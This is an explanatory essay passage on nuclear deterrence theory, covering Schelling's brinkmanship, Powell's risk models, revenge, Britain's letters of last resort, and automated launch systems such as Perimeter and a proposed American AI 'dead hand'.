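If it makes no threat, the attacker strikes and the defender gets 0. The threat is therefore worth making only if *r* is below (1 − P)/(PY). Putting the two limits together gives

1/(1 + X) < *r* < (1 − P)/(PY).

Suppose X is 9, P is 0.2 and Y is 20. The probability of retaliation must then lie between 0.1 and 0.2. A threat of certain retaliation is worth 0.8 − 4, or −3.2, so the defender would do better to make no threat. A threat to retaliate with a probability just above 0.1 deters the same attackers and is worth about 0.4.

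| Further loss from retaliating (Y) | Value of a certain threat | Approximate value of a threat just above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 20 | −3.2 | 0.4 |
| 40 | −7.2 | 0 |

When Y is between 4 and 40, only a fractional threat is worth making. Above 40, no threat is.

The first row applies to a defender that an all-out first strike has already destroyed. A threat that is certain to be carried out is worth 0.7 to this defender, and scaling it down would add only 0.09, so the defender loses little by making the largest threat possible. It still has trouble committing to that threat, because once attacked it would rather do nothing.

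A lottery does not remove that difficulty, because a defender who draws "retaliate" and is free to ignore the result will ignore it. The value of 0.4 in the third row is also correct only if something forces the defender to follow the result.

Schelling admitted that treating P as fixed was a special assumption. He compared it to assuming that a given risk of prison will deter all burglars who steal for money, while nothing will deter those who steal for fun. If burglars instead differ by degrees in how easily they are deterred, a smaller threat deters fewer of them. The smallest threat that works in the model also leaves no room for error. If a defender believes X is 9 when it is really 4, a threat of 0.1 will fail because *r* must be above 0.2.

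A threat can also be carried out by accident when the other side has done nothing wrong, as when a watchdog bites a visitor. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up until a crash is a real danger, to make the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. The driver has to run this risk before the hitchhiker has had time to obey.

If we ignore P and assume that the chance of such an accident is a fifth of *r*, the threat is worth 1 − 0.2*r*(1 + Y). With Y at 20, a certain threat (*r* = 1) is again worth −3.2, and a threat with *r* = 0.1 is worth 0.58. The driver needs a speed that is dangerous enough to frighten the hitchhiker but not so dangerous that they probably both die first.

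### Where the chance comes from

Schelling thought that a country normally has to threaten that it *will* act. A government that says only that it *may* retaliate admits that it could still choose not to, so its enemy will consider which option the government would prefer after an attack. If the enemy guesses that the government would rather not retaliate, and then attacks and nothing happens, it learns that it guessed correctly.

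Chapter 8 describes an exception, a threat of the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure". The enemy gains little by working out what the defender would prefer, because that preference does not settle whether the threat is carried out.

The uncertainty must come from something the threatener does not control. Schelling mentioned accidents, false alarms, mechanical failure, panic, madness and mischief. A government might also misread its enemy's intentions, or realise that the enemy has misread its own. These dangers grow in a crisis, when both sides put their forces on alert and each fears the other will strike first. A Soviet leader who started a crisis would therefore raise the risk of war, even if he was sure that no American president would choose to fight one.

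Governments themselves are another source of uncertainty. Schelling pointed out that a hurried decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished and how forcefully one adviser argues. An officer with delegated authority might decide differently from the president. Secrecy and constitutional doubts limit how much anyone can settle in advance. No government has a firm plan for every contingency, so even an enemy that stole its plans could not be sure what it would do.

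Such a threat can remain credible after it is ignored. Someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has little reason to think the game is safe. Suppose a leader thinks a certain kind of crisis is equally likely to carry a 2 percent risk of war or no risk at all. If he starts one and no war follows, he should still put the chance that the risk is real at about 49.5 percent. A threat of certain retaliation, by contrast, would be shown to be false by a single unpunished attack. The threat that relies on chance does lose credibility with repetition, and after fifty crises without a war, the leader should put the chance that the risk is real at about 27 percent.

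Limited war also raises the risk of all-out war. Schelling therefore pictured American troops in Europe as a series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the danger grew as the Soviet army crossed one after another. The usual view was that the troops formed a tripwire, which would either set off an all-out war or fail to. On Schelling's view, they could deter an invasion even if nobody expected them to win, because they would inflict some losses directly and expose both sides to the risk of a much larger war.

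A threat that leaves something to chance is easier to believe than a threat of massive retaliation, because the defender can carry it out without making its own destruction certain. If the defender threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy advances anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one that both survive. But the defender has to do something to create the risk, such as widening the area of fighting, bringing in new weapons or taking on a reckless ally. It cannot just announce that it was 2 percent ready for war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today.

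Schelling concluded that a side losing a limited war may want to keep the risk of all-out war moderate but above zero, rather than make certain that the war stays limited.

### A curved slope

Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm. Someone standing on it may slip, and neither he nor the people watching can tell exactly how likely that is or how much the next step will increase the risk. People often picture the brink instead as the edge of a cliff, where a leader can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Schelling objected that a threat to jump is no more credible at the edge than anywhere else.

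Brinkmanship means pressuring an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven't got but one more day*, describe it as a "deliberate and controlled loss of control". The threatener tries to control the probability of disaster while giving up control over whether it happens.

The method is especially useful for making an opponent do something, rather than keeping it from starting something. Schelling's example is two people in a boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll drown us both", the other will not believe him, but she may row if he starts rocking the boat. He has to rock it hard enough to frighten her but gently enough that they do not capsize before she starts rowing.

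The risk in these cases accumulates over time. Schelling considered a 1 percent chance of disaster for every week that the enemy refuses to comply. The total risk is nearly 10 percent after ten weeks and about 41 percent after a year. An enemy that needs months to withdraw its army may be unable to end the danger quickly enough for either side.

Schelling's ideal device was a black box containing a roulette wheel, which would spin once a day and start a total war if the wrong number came up. Its owner could not stop it until the enemy complied. In a real crisis, the odds of war are a matter of judgment, and each side can still hope that the other will calm things down first.

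A threat that leaves something to chance suits a defender facing a lesser provocation, such as a blockade of West Berlin. All-out war would be so destructive that a threat to start one over a blocked road is hard to believe. But a government might really send a column of troops down the road, and doing so creates some danger of a larger war. The situation could still get much worse, so both sides have a reason to stop.

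An all-out first strike leaves no such room. The attacker has already started the war it was supposed to fear sliding into, and the only thing left to chance is whether the surviving forces fire. The earlier example, with Y at 0.5, showed that a smaller threat would be little help to this defender. The defender needs a reason or a mechanism for retaliating at all, so proposals for automatic launch suit its case better. Raising the tension beforehand could even provoke the pre-emptive attack that Schell feared.

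### Powell's contest in risk

Schelling did not work out how far each side would climb down the slope before giving up. The political scientist Robert Powell built models to answer this. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, treated a crisis as bargaining between states that are unsure of each other's resolve. (MAD stands for mutually assured destruction.)

Later, Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defined resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that a state would run in order to prevail. Let *w* be the value of prevailing, *s* the cost of submitting and *d* the cost of disaster. Running a risk *r* and then winning is worth *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*, while submitting is worth −*s*. The two are equal when *r* reaches

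R = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

If *w* and *s* are both 1 and *d* is 19, R is 0.1. If the loss from submitting is 5 instead, R rises to 0.3. The formula also covers the attacker in the earlier game, which loses nothing by holding back. Here *s* is 0, *w* is 1 and *d* is X, so the attacker's resolve is 1/(1 + X). Deterring it requires a risk greater than its resolve.

Powell compared a crisis to an auction in which the bids are risks. Each side decides how long it is willing to hold out as the danger grows, and the side willing to hold out longer wins unless disaster comes first. Both sides run the risk until the loser quits, so the loser's bid determines how much risk each of them runs.

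If both states know which is more resolute, there is no crisis. The less resolute state can see that it would run a risk of war and still have to back down, so it does not escalate. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute, and they are most dangerous when neither has good grounds for thinking so.

Even then, states in the model are cautious. In Powell's example, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent runs only about a 1.5 percent risk of disaster. It would accept a 10 percent risk if that guaranteed victory, but taking more risk makes victory only more likely, not certain. These percentages depend on the numbers Powell chose, so they are not estimates of the danger in any real crisis.

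The more resolute side does not always win. One reason, in the auction model, is that a state will press harder if its opponent believes it is tough, so a reputation for toughness can make up for some lack of resolve. Using a different model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) found that greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail, and concluded that describing brinkmanship as a contest of resolve is misleading.

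These models left out military strength. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell added a trade-off that leaders had faced in some real crises: using more force also raises the risk of escalation. In his model, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve.

Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) questions whether more force always brings more risk. Schram assumes that evenly matched armies fight longer wars, and that longer wars leave more time for a nuclear accident. A state may therefore try to reduce the risk by using overwhelming force and finishing quickly. Schram suggests this may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956, a response that is hard to reconcile with a theory that predicts restraint.

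Schram's model also shows that a shared risk can deter the defender instead of the attacker. Deterrence requires that the defender be willing to fight and that the attacker expect fighting to be worse than leaving things alone. In a simple version, both sides place the same value *v* on the disputed territory and face the same ongoing harm *k* from war, including the danger of a nuclear exchange. The defender will fight only if its chance of winning is at least 1 − *v*/*k*, and the attacker will stay away only if that chance is at least *v*/*k*.

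Suppose nuclear danger raises *k* from 4 to 5. If *v* is 3, the defender needs a 60 percent chance of winning to deter an attack, down from 75 percent, so it can rely on fewer conventional arms. If *v* is 2, it needs a 60 percent chance, up from 50 percent, because the danger has made it less willing to fight. It then has to buy more conventional arms to deter the same attack.

A threat that leaves something to chance may suit lesser provocations, but it is weaker when the defender does not care much about what it is defending. Schram's model applies only to stakes short of national survival, so it does not address the all-out case.

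Some conventional threats may not depend on chance. *Threading the Needle* (2025) presents a theory in which a challenger coerces a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening a limited military success. The challenger needs an operation that can achieve its aim without escalating to the level it wants to avoid. If this is how the pressure works, the challenger tries to keep the risk of nuclear war low rather than using it as leverage.

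### Somebody still chooses

*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) raises a more basic difficulty. An accident can sink a ship or shoot down an aircraft, but someone then has to decide how to respond. Even if a nuclear weapon went off by mistake, there would be no nuclear war unless a leader chose to retaliate.

Pauly and McDermott discuss another of Schelling's analogies, in which two mountaineers stand roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other over, but either can frighten the other by dancing near the edge. Pauly and McDermott think the mountain has ledges. A climber who slips will probably land on one, hurt but able to decide whether to climb back up, and jumping into the abyss from any ledge would still be irrational.

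Backward induction then applies again. If both leaders were perfectly rational, each would stop at every ledge and could count on the other to do the same, so the accident would carry no risk of all-out war. In a 1985 article that Pauly and McDermott quote, Powell similarly argued that the threat relies on "a particular irrational act".

Suppose that a crisis has a 20 percent chance of producing a serious accident, and that a leader has a 25 percent chance of escalating in response to one. The risk of disaster is then 5 percent. An attacker willing to tolerate a risk of up to 10 percent would accept this, but would not accept the 20 percent risk it would face if every accident led automatically to war.

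Pauly and McDermott do not conclude that brinkmanship is impossible. They think that the choices themselves are unpredictable, because frightened, angry or humiliated people make them. They distinguish three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Examples | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | A mechanical failure, or a warning shot that hits | The leader, who has to respond to the event |
| Self-control | Panic, rage or a misread radar signal | The leader, who cannot control an impulse or is acting on a mistake |
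| Control of others | An officer with authority to launch, or an enemy in a limited war | The officer or the enemy |

Most of the examples, including panic, false alarms and mischief, were on Schelling's own list, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Schelling did not think that every war would start without a decision. But he did not develop his account of the decision that follows an accident, and that decision affects the size of the risk.

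Pauly and McDermott cite evidence that anger makes people take more risks and expect to win, while fear makes them more pessimistic and cautious. A near miss might therefore enrage one leader, making war more likely, but frighten another into caution. None of the experiments put anyone in charge of nuclear weapons, so they are better evidence that leaders are hard to predict than of what a leader would do.

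A leader also cannot easily fake a loss of self-control. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war, which he called his "madman theory". In October 1969 he sent eighteen B-52s carrying thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. The bluff failed. Nguyen Co Thach, a North Vietnamese official, later said that his side had watched American troops going home and concluded that Nixon's stick was getting smaller. The flights were still dangerous, and two bombers came unsafely close to each other, but a real risk gives no leverage if the other side fails to notice it or draws the wrong lesson from it.

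The third mechanism is much older than nuclear weapons. In 1757 the French general Montcalm, who was besieging the British at Fort William Henry, warned them that once his cannon opened fire, he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week and then surrendered in return for safe passage. Montcalm's allies had come a long way for plunder and felt that the terms had cheated them of it. They attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties.

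Montcalm had made almost exactly the threat that Schelling described, and it was true. The British did not surrender immediately, and they suffered the punishment after they had complied. Schelling's driver runs the same risk when he speeds up. Someone who really has lost control cannot promise safety in return for obedience, so the other side has less reason to obey.

### Did leaders believe it?

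Historians have doubted whether wars start the way Schelling supposed. Introducing a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article about the psychology of brinkmanship (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues 2023), Jacques Hymans recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's work on the outbreak of the First World War. Trachtenberg found little evidence that statesmen lost control of events in July 1914, which strategists had long treated as the great example of such a loss. He argued that the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, chose to give up control and let events take their course. Hymans notes that other scholars dispute this reading.

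Hymans also suggests that Schelling's idea stayed in university courses and government policies out of habit, though few people really believed in it. Joshua Rovner, another participant, considers the possibility that these threats bring neither leverage nor much danger. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, whom Pauly and McDermott cite, speak of a "brinkmanship myth". Such sceptics point out that leaders in a crisis usually try to keep control.

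The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the hardest case for the sceptics. The Soviet Union had secretly begun to install missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy considered an air strike but started with a naval blockade, which destroyed no missiles. According to Dixit and colleagues, he usually chose the mildest option his advisers discussed, and the navy let some ships through after a cursory inspection or none. The Soviet leadership had decided on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war, but the Americans did not know this.

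Despite this caution, the situation became more dangerous. On 27 October Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane with a missile, without permission from Moscow. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters that went to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles. That day Kennedy's advisers planned an air strike for early the next week. The following morning Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and had privately offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, so fear was not Khrushchev's only reason for agreeing.

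Trachtenberg's study of the crisis supports part of Schelling's theory. According to Powell, Trachtenberg found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side. They accepted some risk of war and deliberately manipulated that risk to influence Soviet choices. Powell adds that reluctance to raise the risk is not evidence against brinkmanship, because a state in his model does so only when giving in looks worse.

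Kennedy had set out similar reasoning a year earlier, during the crisis over Berlin. In a letter of instructions to NATO's commander, Lauris Norstad, he wrote that the Soviets would not believe in the nuclear deterrent unless they saw that NATO was ready to fight at a lower level, and so realised how great the risk of escalation was. He acknowledged that the allies would only partly control when and how nuclear weapons were used.

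In the roundtable with Hymans and colleagues, Janice Gross Stein describes how the United States dealt with Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine. It neither gave in nor made nuclear threats of its own, and it warned of a severe conventional response if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon. Washington was trying to make its reaction easier to predict, the opposite of what Schelling's theory implies it should do. Pauly and McDermott concede in reply that this restraint seems to have brought some stability and that luck may have played a larger part than anyone likes to admit.

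The doubts count more against brinkmanship as a deliberate strategy than against the danger it exploits. Schelling thought that a government could make the threat whether or not it knew it was doing so. An attacker who worries that a crisis may get out of control has a reason to hold back, even if the defender is doing all it can to contain the crisis.

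## Revenge, standing orders and automatic retaliation

After an all-out first strike, the defender needs either a motive for firing its remaining weapons or an arrangement that will fire them without one. Revenge could be the motive. Governments and strategists have turned to two kinds of arrangement, orders that a leader writes in advance and machines that automate the decision to fire.

### A small desire for revenge

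Earlier, revenge was one of the things that could make Y negative. This section treats it separately for clarity. Let Y be the defender's further loss from retaliating, excluding revenge, and let V be the value the defender places on revenge, measured on the same scale. After an attack, the defender gets 0 by doing nothing and V − Y by retaliating, so it retaliates if V is greater than Y.

A mild preference for revenge is enough to make leaders retaliate when Y, the further loss their country would suffer by doing so, is close to zero, though only a fanatic would retaliate when Y is large. If a ruined country would lose a further 0.05 by retaliating, and its leaders value revenge at 0.06, they will fire. An attacker who knows this and would lose 9 from the retaliation holds back.

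The attacker can be deterred without knowing V exactly. Suppose it thinks V is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that V exceeds Y is then 1 − Y, and if X is 9, the attacker holds back when that chance is above 0.1.

| Further loss from retaliating (Y) | Chance of retaliation | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| 1.5 | 0 | No |

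Nobody knows how strongly heads of government would want revenge, so the figures only illustrate the pattern. The last row uses the loss from Powell's example of a limited Soviet challenge. Revenge helps most in the all-out case and least against small provocations, while the reverse is true of Schelling's threats that rely on chance.

But Y is close to zero only if the leaders care little about the people their counterattack would kill. Schell thought that retaliation might finish off the human species. A leader who gives great weight to that risk would need an enormous desire for revenge to outweigh it.

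McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, argue that the desire for revenge is universal and evolved because it deters. Chimpanzees and bonobos also retaliate, alone and in groups, which suggests that the tendency is at least as old as the ancestor they share with humans, which lived five to seven million years ago. But people usually take revenge because they expect it to feel good, not because they want to deter anyone, and the expected pleasure overrides the calculation that might have stopped them.

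Unlike the value of a reputation, the pleasure of striking back does not depend on having a future.

McDermott and colleagues also distinguish revenge, the desire to make the other side suffer and perhaps to eliminate it, from negative reciprocity, the cooler habit of responding in kind and in proportion. They warn that leaders often can't tell which of the two motivates an opponent, and may miss a chance of compromise because they assume the opponent is driven by hatred.

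In one experiment, Swiss researchers scanned the brains of people who had trusted a partner in a game to share a pot of money and then learned that the partner had kept it all. The victims had a minute to think about punishing the partner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011), the decision set off a rush of activity in the caudate nucleus, a brain area that processes rewards and responds to cocaine and nicotine.

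The experiment supports the idea that people look forward to punishing someone who has wronged them, but it is weak evidence about nuclear war. The players had lost some money and could punish the person who took it. A nuclear counterattack would mostly kill people who had no part in the decision to attack, and Lewis thought that even an understandable desire for vengeance could not excuse killing them.

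McDermott and colleagues also argue from history. They say that if everyone believed leaders would retaliate only when it was rational, each side would be tempted to strike first. Deterrence has been more stable than that, so they conclude that people must find nuclear vengeance believable. But Lewis's and Bundy's accounts fit the same history, since an attacker who doesn't know what would happen also has reason to hold back. Revenge is better seen as one of the outcomes that attacker has to worry about, and probably the easiest to imagine.

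McDermott and colleagues think that small groups of advisers or soldiers stationed in an ally's territory also deter attacks partly through anger. They would not make a successful defence any more likely, but their deaths would make the country that sent them want revenge. In the terms used here, these deployments raise V in a case where Y is high.

A leader who doesn't feel vengeful can still adopt a policy that imitates vengeance. According to McDermott and colleagues, such a policy would have to make retaliation dependable, automatic, irreversible and out of proportion to the offence. Britain's arrangements for its submarines partly meet these requirements.

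### The letters of last resort

Britain is small enough that a single large attack could destroy both its government and its communications. Its nuclear weapons are all on four submarines, and at least one has been on patrol continuously since 1969. Only the prime minister, who may name deputies in a crisis, can order a launch. An attacker might therefore hope to kill everyone who could give the order.

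The letters of last resort are meant to remove that hope. John Gower, a rear admiral who used to oversee policy on Britain's nuclear command system, described the procedure (Gower, 2019). Soon after taking office, each prime minister receives a briefing on the options from Cabinet Office staff, then writes to the commanding officer of each submarine with a final instruction in case an attack has destroyed the chain of command. Nobody but the prime minister knows what is in the letters. The government made the arrangement formally public only in 2008.

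The four options usually listed are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia, or to let the commander decide. The list is unofficial. In 2026 the Ministry of Defence replied to a freedom-of-information request that it held no information on the options, as Tom Pashby reported in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*.

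Prime ministers still write these letters. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) described writing them as one of a new prime minister's least known but most important tasks. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the old letters unread.

A commander on patrol cannot radio home to ask what has happened, because the signal might reveal the submarine's position, so he has to infer it from silence. Under the 1983 procedure for the older Polaris submarines, the commander first opened a letter from the head of the fleet, which set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter. He could open the first letter if there had been an evident nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval communications from the country had stopped for four hours. According to a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007), one of the last tests is to check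 over several days whether BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, *Today*, has gone off the air.

Gower describes the present checks only as complex, exhaustive and slow. Once a commander has completed them, he has what he needs to fire. The submarines have no permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code from outside. The submarines also carry enough information to attack a wide range of possible enemies.

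The delay protects against a false alarm, but it uses up the first hours, when Lewis's argument for a counterattack is strongest. After several days of silence, the letters apply to a case very close to Schell's, in which the government is dead, much of the country has probably been destroyed, and a counterattack could achieve little except vengeance.

### What an attacker can infer from a sealed letter

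A prime minister who accepts Schell's argument can write "do not retaliate" without weakening deterrence, because the attacker never sees the letter. Gower similarly argues that the attacker cannot rule out that the prime minister has ordered a strike, whatever the letter contains.

So the letter does not commit the prime minister to anything beforehand. It provides a bluff that is unusually hard to detect. The spies and leaks that Kavka's defender feared are less of a danger here, because only the prime minister knows what the letter says and need never tell anyone. The case resembles McMahan's bluffing head of state, except that a British crew can fire without a code from the prime minister.

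The letters can deter even if the attacker suspects that they forbid retaliation. It may suspect this because a prime minister has no need to order retaliation. Suppose that, if the letter does order it, there is an 80 percent chance that the commander will read the letter, obey and hit his targets. With X at 9, the attacker holds back if the overall chance of retaliation is above 10 percent. Since 80 percent of 12.5 percent is 10 percent, the letters deter if more than one prime minister in eight would order retaliation and the attacker can't tell which kind it is facing.

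The attacker has some evidence of what a minister would decide, because a few former ministers have discussed it. According to Knight's *Finger on the nuclear button*, an article written for a BBC documentary in 2008, only two people who might have had to decide had said what they would have done. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, told the historian Peter Hennessy in 1988 that he would have given the order if he had felt it necessary. He added that, if he had lived, "I would never, never have forgiven myself."

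The other was Denis Healey. As defence secretary in the 1960s, he was one of the people who would have decided whether to retaliate if the prime minister, Harold Wilson, had been killed. He would have been in a bunker with the head of Bomber Command. Healey told the BBC that even with Soviet weapons already falling on Britain, he thought he would have refused, because "most of the people you kill would be innocent civilians".

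According to The American Prospect (2008), Healey had to hide his refusal to retaliate during exercises to keep his job. If the Soviet Union had learned of it, it would have had more reason to kill Wilson first. Healey's refusal also counts against the claim that the desire for revenge is universal and automatic, or at least that it determines what people do. However, both Healey and Callaghan were describing an imagined attack from the safety of old age.

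Tony Blair gave no answer. He told Hennessy that signing the letters had been "surreal" and asked how anyone could know the right thing to do in those circumstances, as Rampen (2017) reported in *Tony Blair talks about life as “a Trot” and pressing the nuclear button*. His position is harder than that of Lewis's commander, who at least knows that an attack has happened. A prime minister writing a letter has to choose a response to a war that has not started, against a country that may not yet be an enemy.

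### Kahn's doomsday machine

A British commander still has to choose, but Kavka's retaliation-agents included machines, which would leave no one a choice after an attack. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had described the extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960).

Kahn helped to popularise the phrase "the rationality of irrationality", which means it can be rational to commit in advance to an act that would be irrational when the time came. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two cars race towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

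Kahn's doomsday machine was an imaginary device that could destroy all human life. Its owner would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American territory, the computer would set the device off, so an enemy could not count on the owner deciding not to retaliate.

Kahn used the doomsday machine to show what was wrong with judging a deterrent only by how well it deters, and he did not recommend building one. If the machine failed to deter an attack, it would kill too many people, and do so too automatically.

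The game shows that the machine is also needlessly destructive. A threat has to be terrible only when the chance of retaliation is low. If retaliation is certain, any X above zero will deter an attacker who would otherwise gain from striking. A fully automatic system could deter with a modest punishment if the attacker knew about it, believed in it and correctly judged the harm. A larger punishment would mainly make an accident worse.

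In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet told the Americans. The machine can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it, so it can only carry out the punishment.

### Perimeter, or "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union later built a real system called Perimeter, often known in the West as Dead Hand. Despite the nickname, most accounts describe it as only partly automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, give the sequence as follows:

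1. Somebody had to switch the system on.
2. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link was dead, it treated the leaders as dead too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

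Accounts differ slightly on what happened in the bunker. In Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of all the remaining Soviet missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that would itself fire the communication rockets after transferring authority to local commanders. It notes that experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

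If Field's version is right, Perimeter automated the judgment that the leaders were dead and the transfer of their authority, but left the final decision to fire to the officers in the bunker. They would have faced much the same question as a British submarine commander, with less time and no letter of last resort. An officer who shared Healey's view of retaliation might have refused to fire.

That makes Perimeter a weaker but safer commitment than Kahn's machine. An attacker who killed the leadership could still hope that the officers would do nothing, but a faulty seismic sensor could not have started a war unless the link to Moscow had also failed and the officers had believed what they saw.

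Moscow did not advertise Perimeter during the Cold War, so the system can have done little to frighten Washington. It could still have helped the Soviet leaders, who had less need to launch on an uncertain warning if they trusted that someone would retaliate after their deaths.

Little is publicly known about Perimeter's current condition. Field mentions reports that it is still in place, and Schwartz and Horowitz say it may still be active in some form.

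### Are automated threats more credible?

No state has openly threatened an enemy with automatic nuclear launch, so there are no historical cases to study. Schwartz and Horowitz instead ran three survey experiments in Britain. They expected automation to make threats more believable because a computer would launch even if doing so were irrational, unless it had been programmed not to.

The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin warns that if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British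 and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second they have also confirmed that the automatic system is on.

The participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support crossing the line, which measured the threat's effectiveness.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about 400 for each version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. For the second experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might have an override. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of parliament. Because that sample was small, each MP read both versions in random order.

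| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the red line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of a mistaken launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about the human-controlled one. Overall support for crossing it was still between 42 and 47 percent. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to shift all three against Russia, and suggest that opinions were already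 so strong that they had little room to change.

The MPs' answers are the most puzzling. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's research, reports that the MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at 38.5 percent on average for the human-controlled threat and 39.1 percent for the automated one. Yet automation made them less willing to cross the line, though by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

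Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, partly because nobody can bargain with it. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to something as unprecedented as an automated threat.

All the participants in the first experiment began with a version in which Putin warned NATO to stay out but did not mention nuclear weapons. After reading it, 35 percent thought a nuclear strike more likely than not, and 54 percent supported using missiles and aircraft. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56 percent thought a strike more likely than not, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell to 45 percent. Among the MPs, the estimated chance of a strike rose from 34.3 percent for the vague warning to 38.5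 percent for the explicit human-controlled threat. This was a larger rise than automation then added, so Putin could have achieved much of the effect with an explicit threat alone.

These results have little bearing on the problem Schell raised. In the scenario, Russia is trying to keep others out of a war it started, or to make NATO abandon a promise to an ally. It threatens to use at least one weapon, because Schwartz and Horowitz thought a threat of a massive strike might be inherently hard to believe. A defender answering an all-out first strike has already lost what Russia would risk by retaliating, and its threat may be credible enough without a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz leave longer-term deterrence to future research.

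The scenario also assumes that the other side believes the system exists, but convincing them is the hardest step. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders dislike giving up control, so an enemy may doubt that they have done it. Leaders could hardly share the source code as proof, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation gives an advantage, states have a reason to pretend they have it, so an enemy might be unable to tell a real system from a bluff.

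They call the effects "meaningful but modest", which seems right for the public. For the MPs, whose views matter more to an actual decision, the evidence shows a small change in willingness but not the change in belief that was supposed to cause it.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 two American deterrence experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an automated system of its own. According to Field, they feared that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI were leaving a president too little time to respond. An AI system with "predetermined response decisions" could detect an attack, choose a response and direct the forces much faster.

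They also considered three alternatives: strengthening the second strike, being willing to strike first on warning that an enemy was preparing to attack, and placing nuclear weapons near adversaries' borders to push them into arms control talks. They pointed out that a second strike comes only after a first strike has landed, and they seemed to prefer the AI system to all three.

A faster launch would save the defender's own missiles, by firing them before the enemy destroyed them in their silos, but it would not save the cities that the incoming missiles were about to hit. A country with submarines at sea has less need to launch quickly. Horowitz objected to Field that a state with a secure second strike can tolerate a shorter warning because it will always be able to retaliate later.

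Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system would also be more exposed to false alarms than Perimeter, because it would assess the incoming threat itself and could launch before anything had exploded. Perimeter required an explosion and a dead communications link.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. A system with Perimeter's logic would not have launched anything that night, because no bomb had gone off, but one that acted on warnings alone might have.

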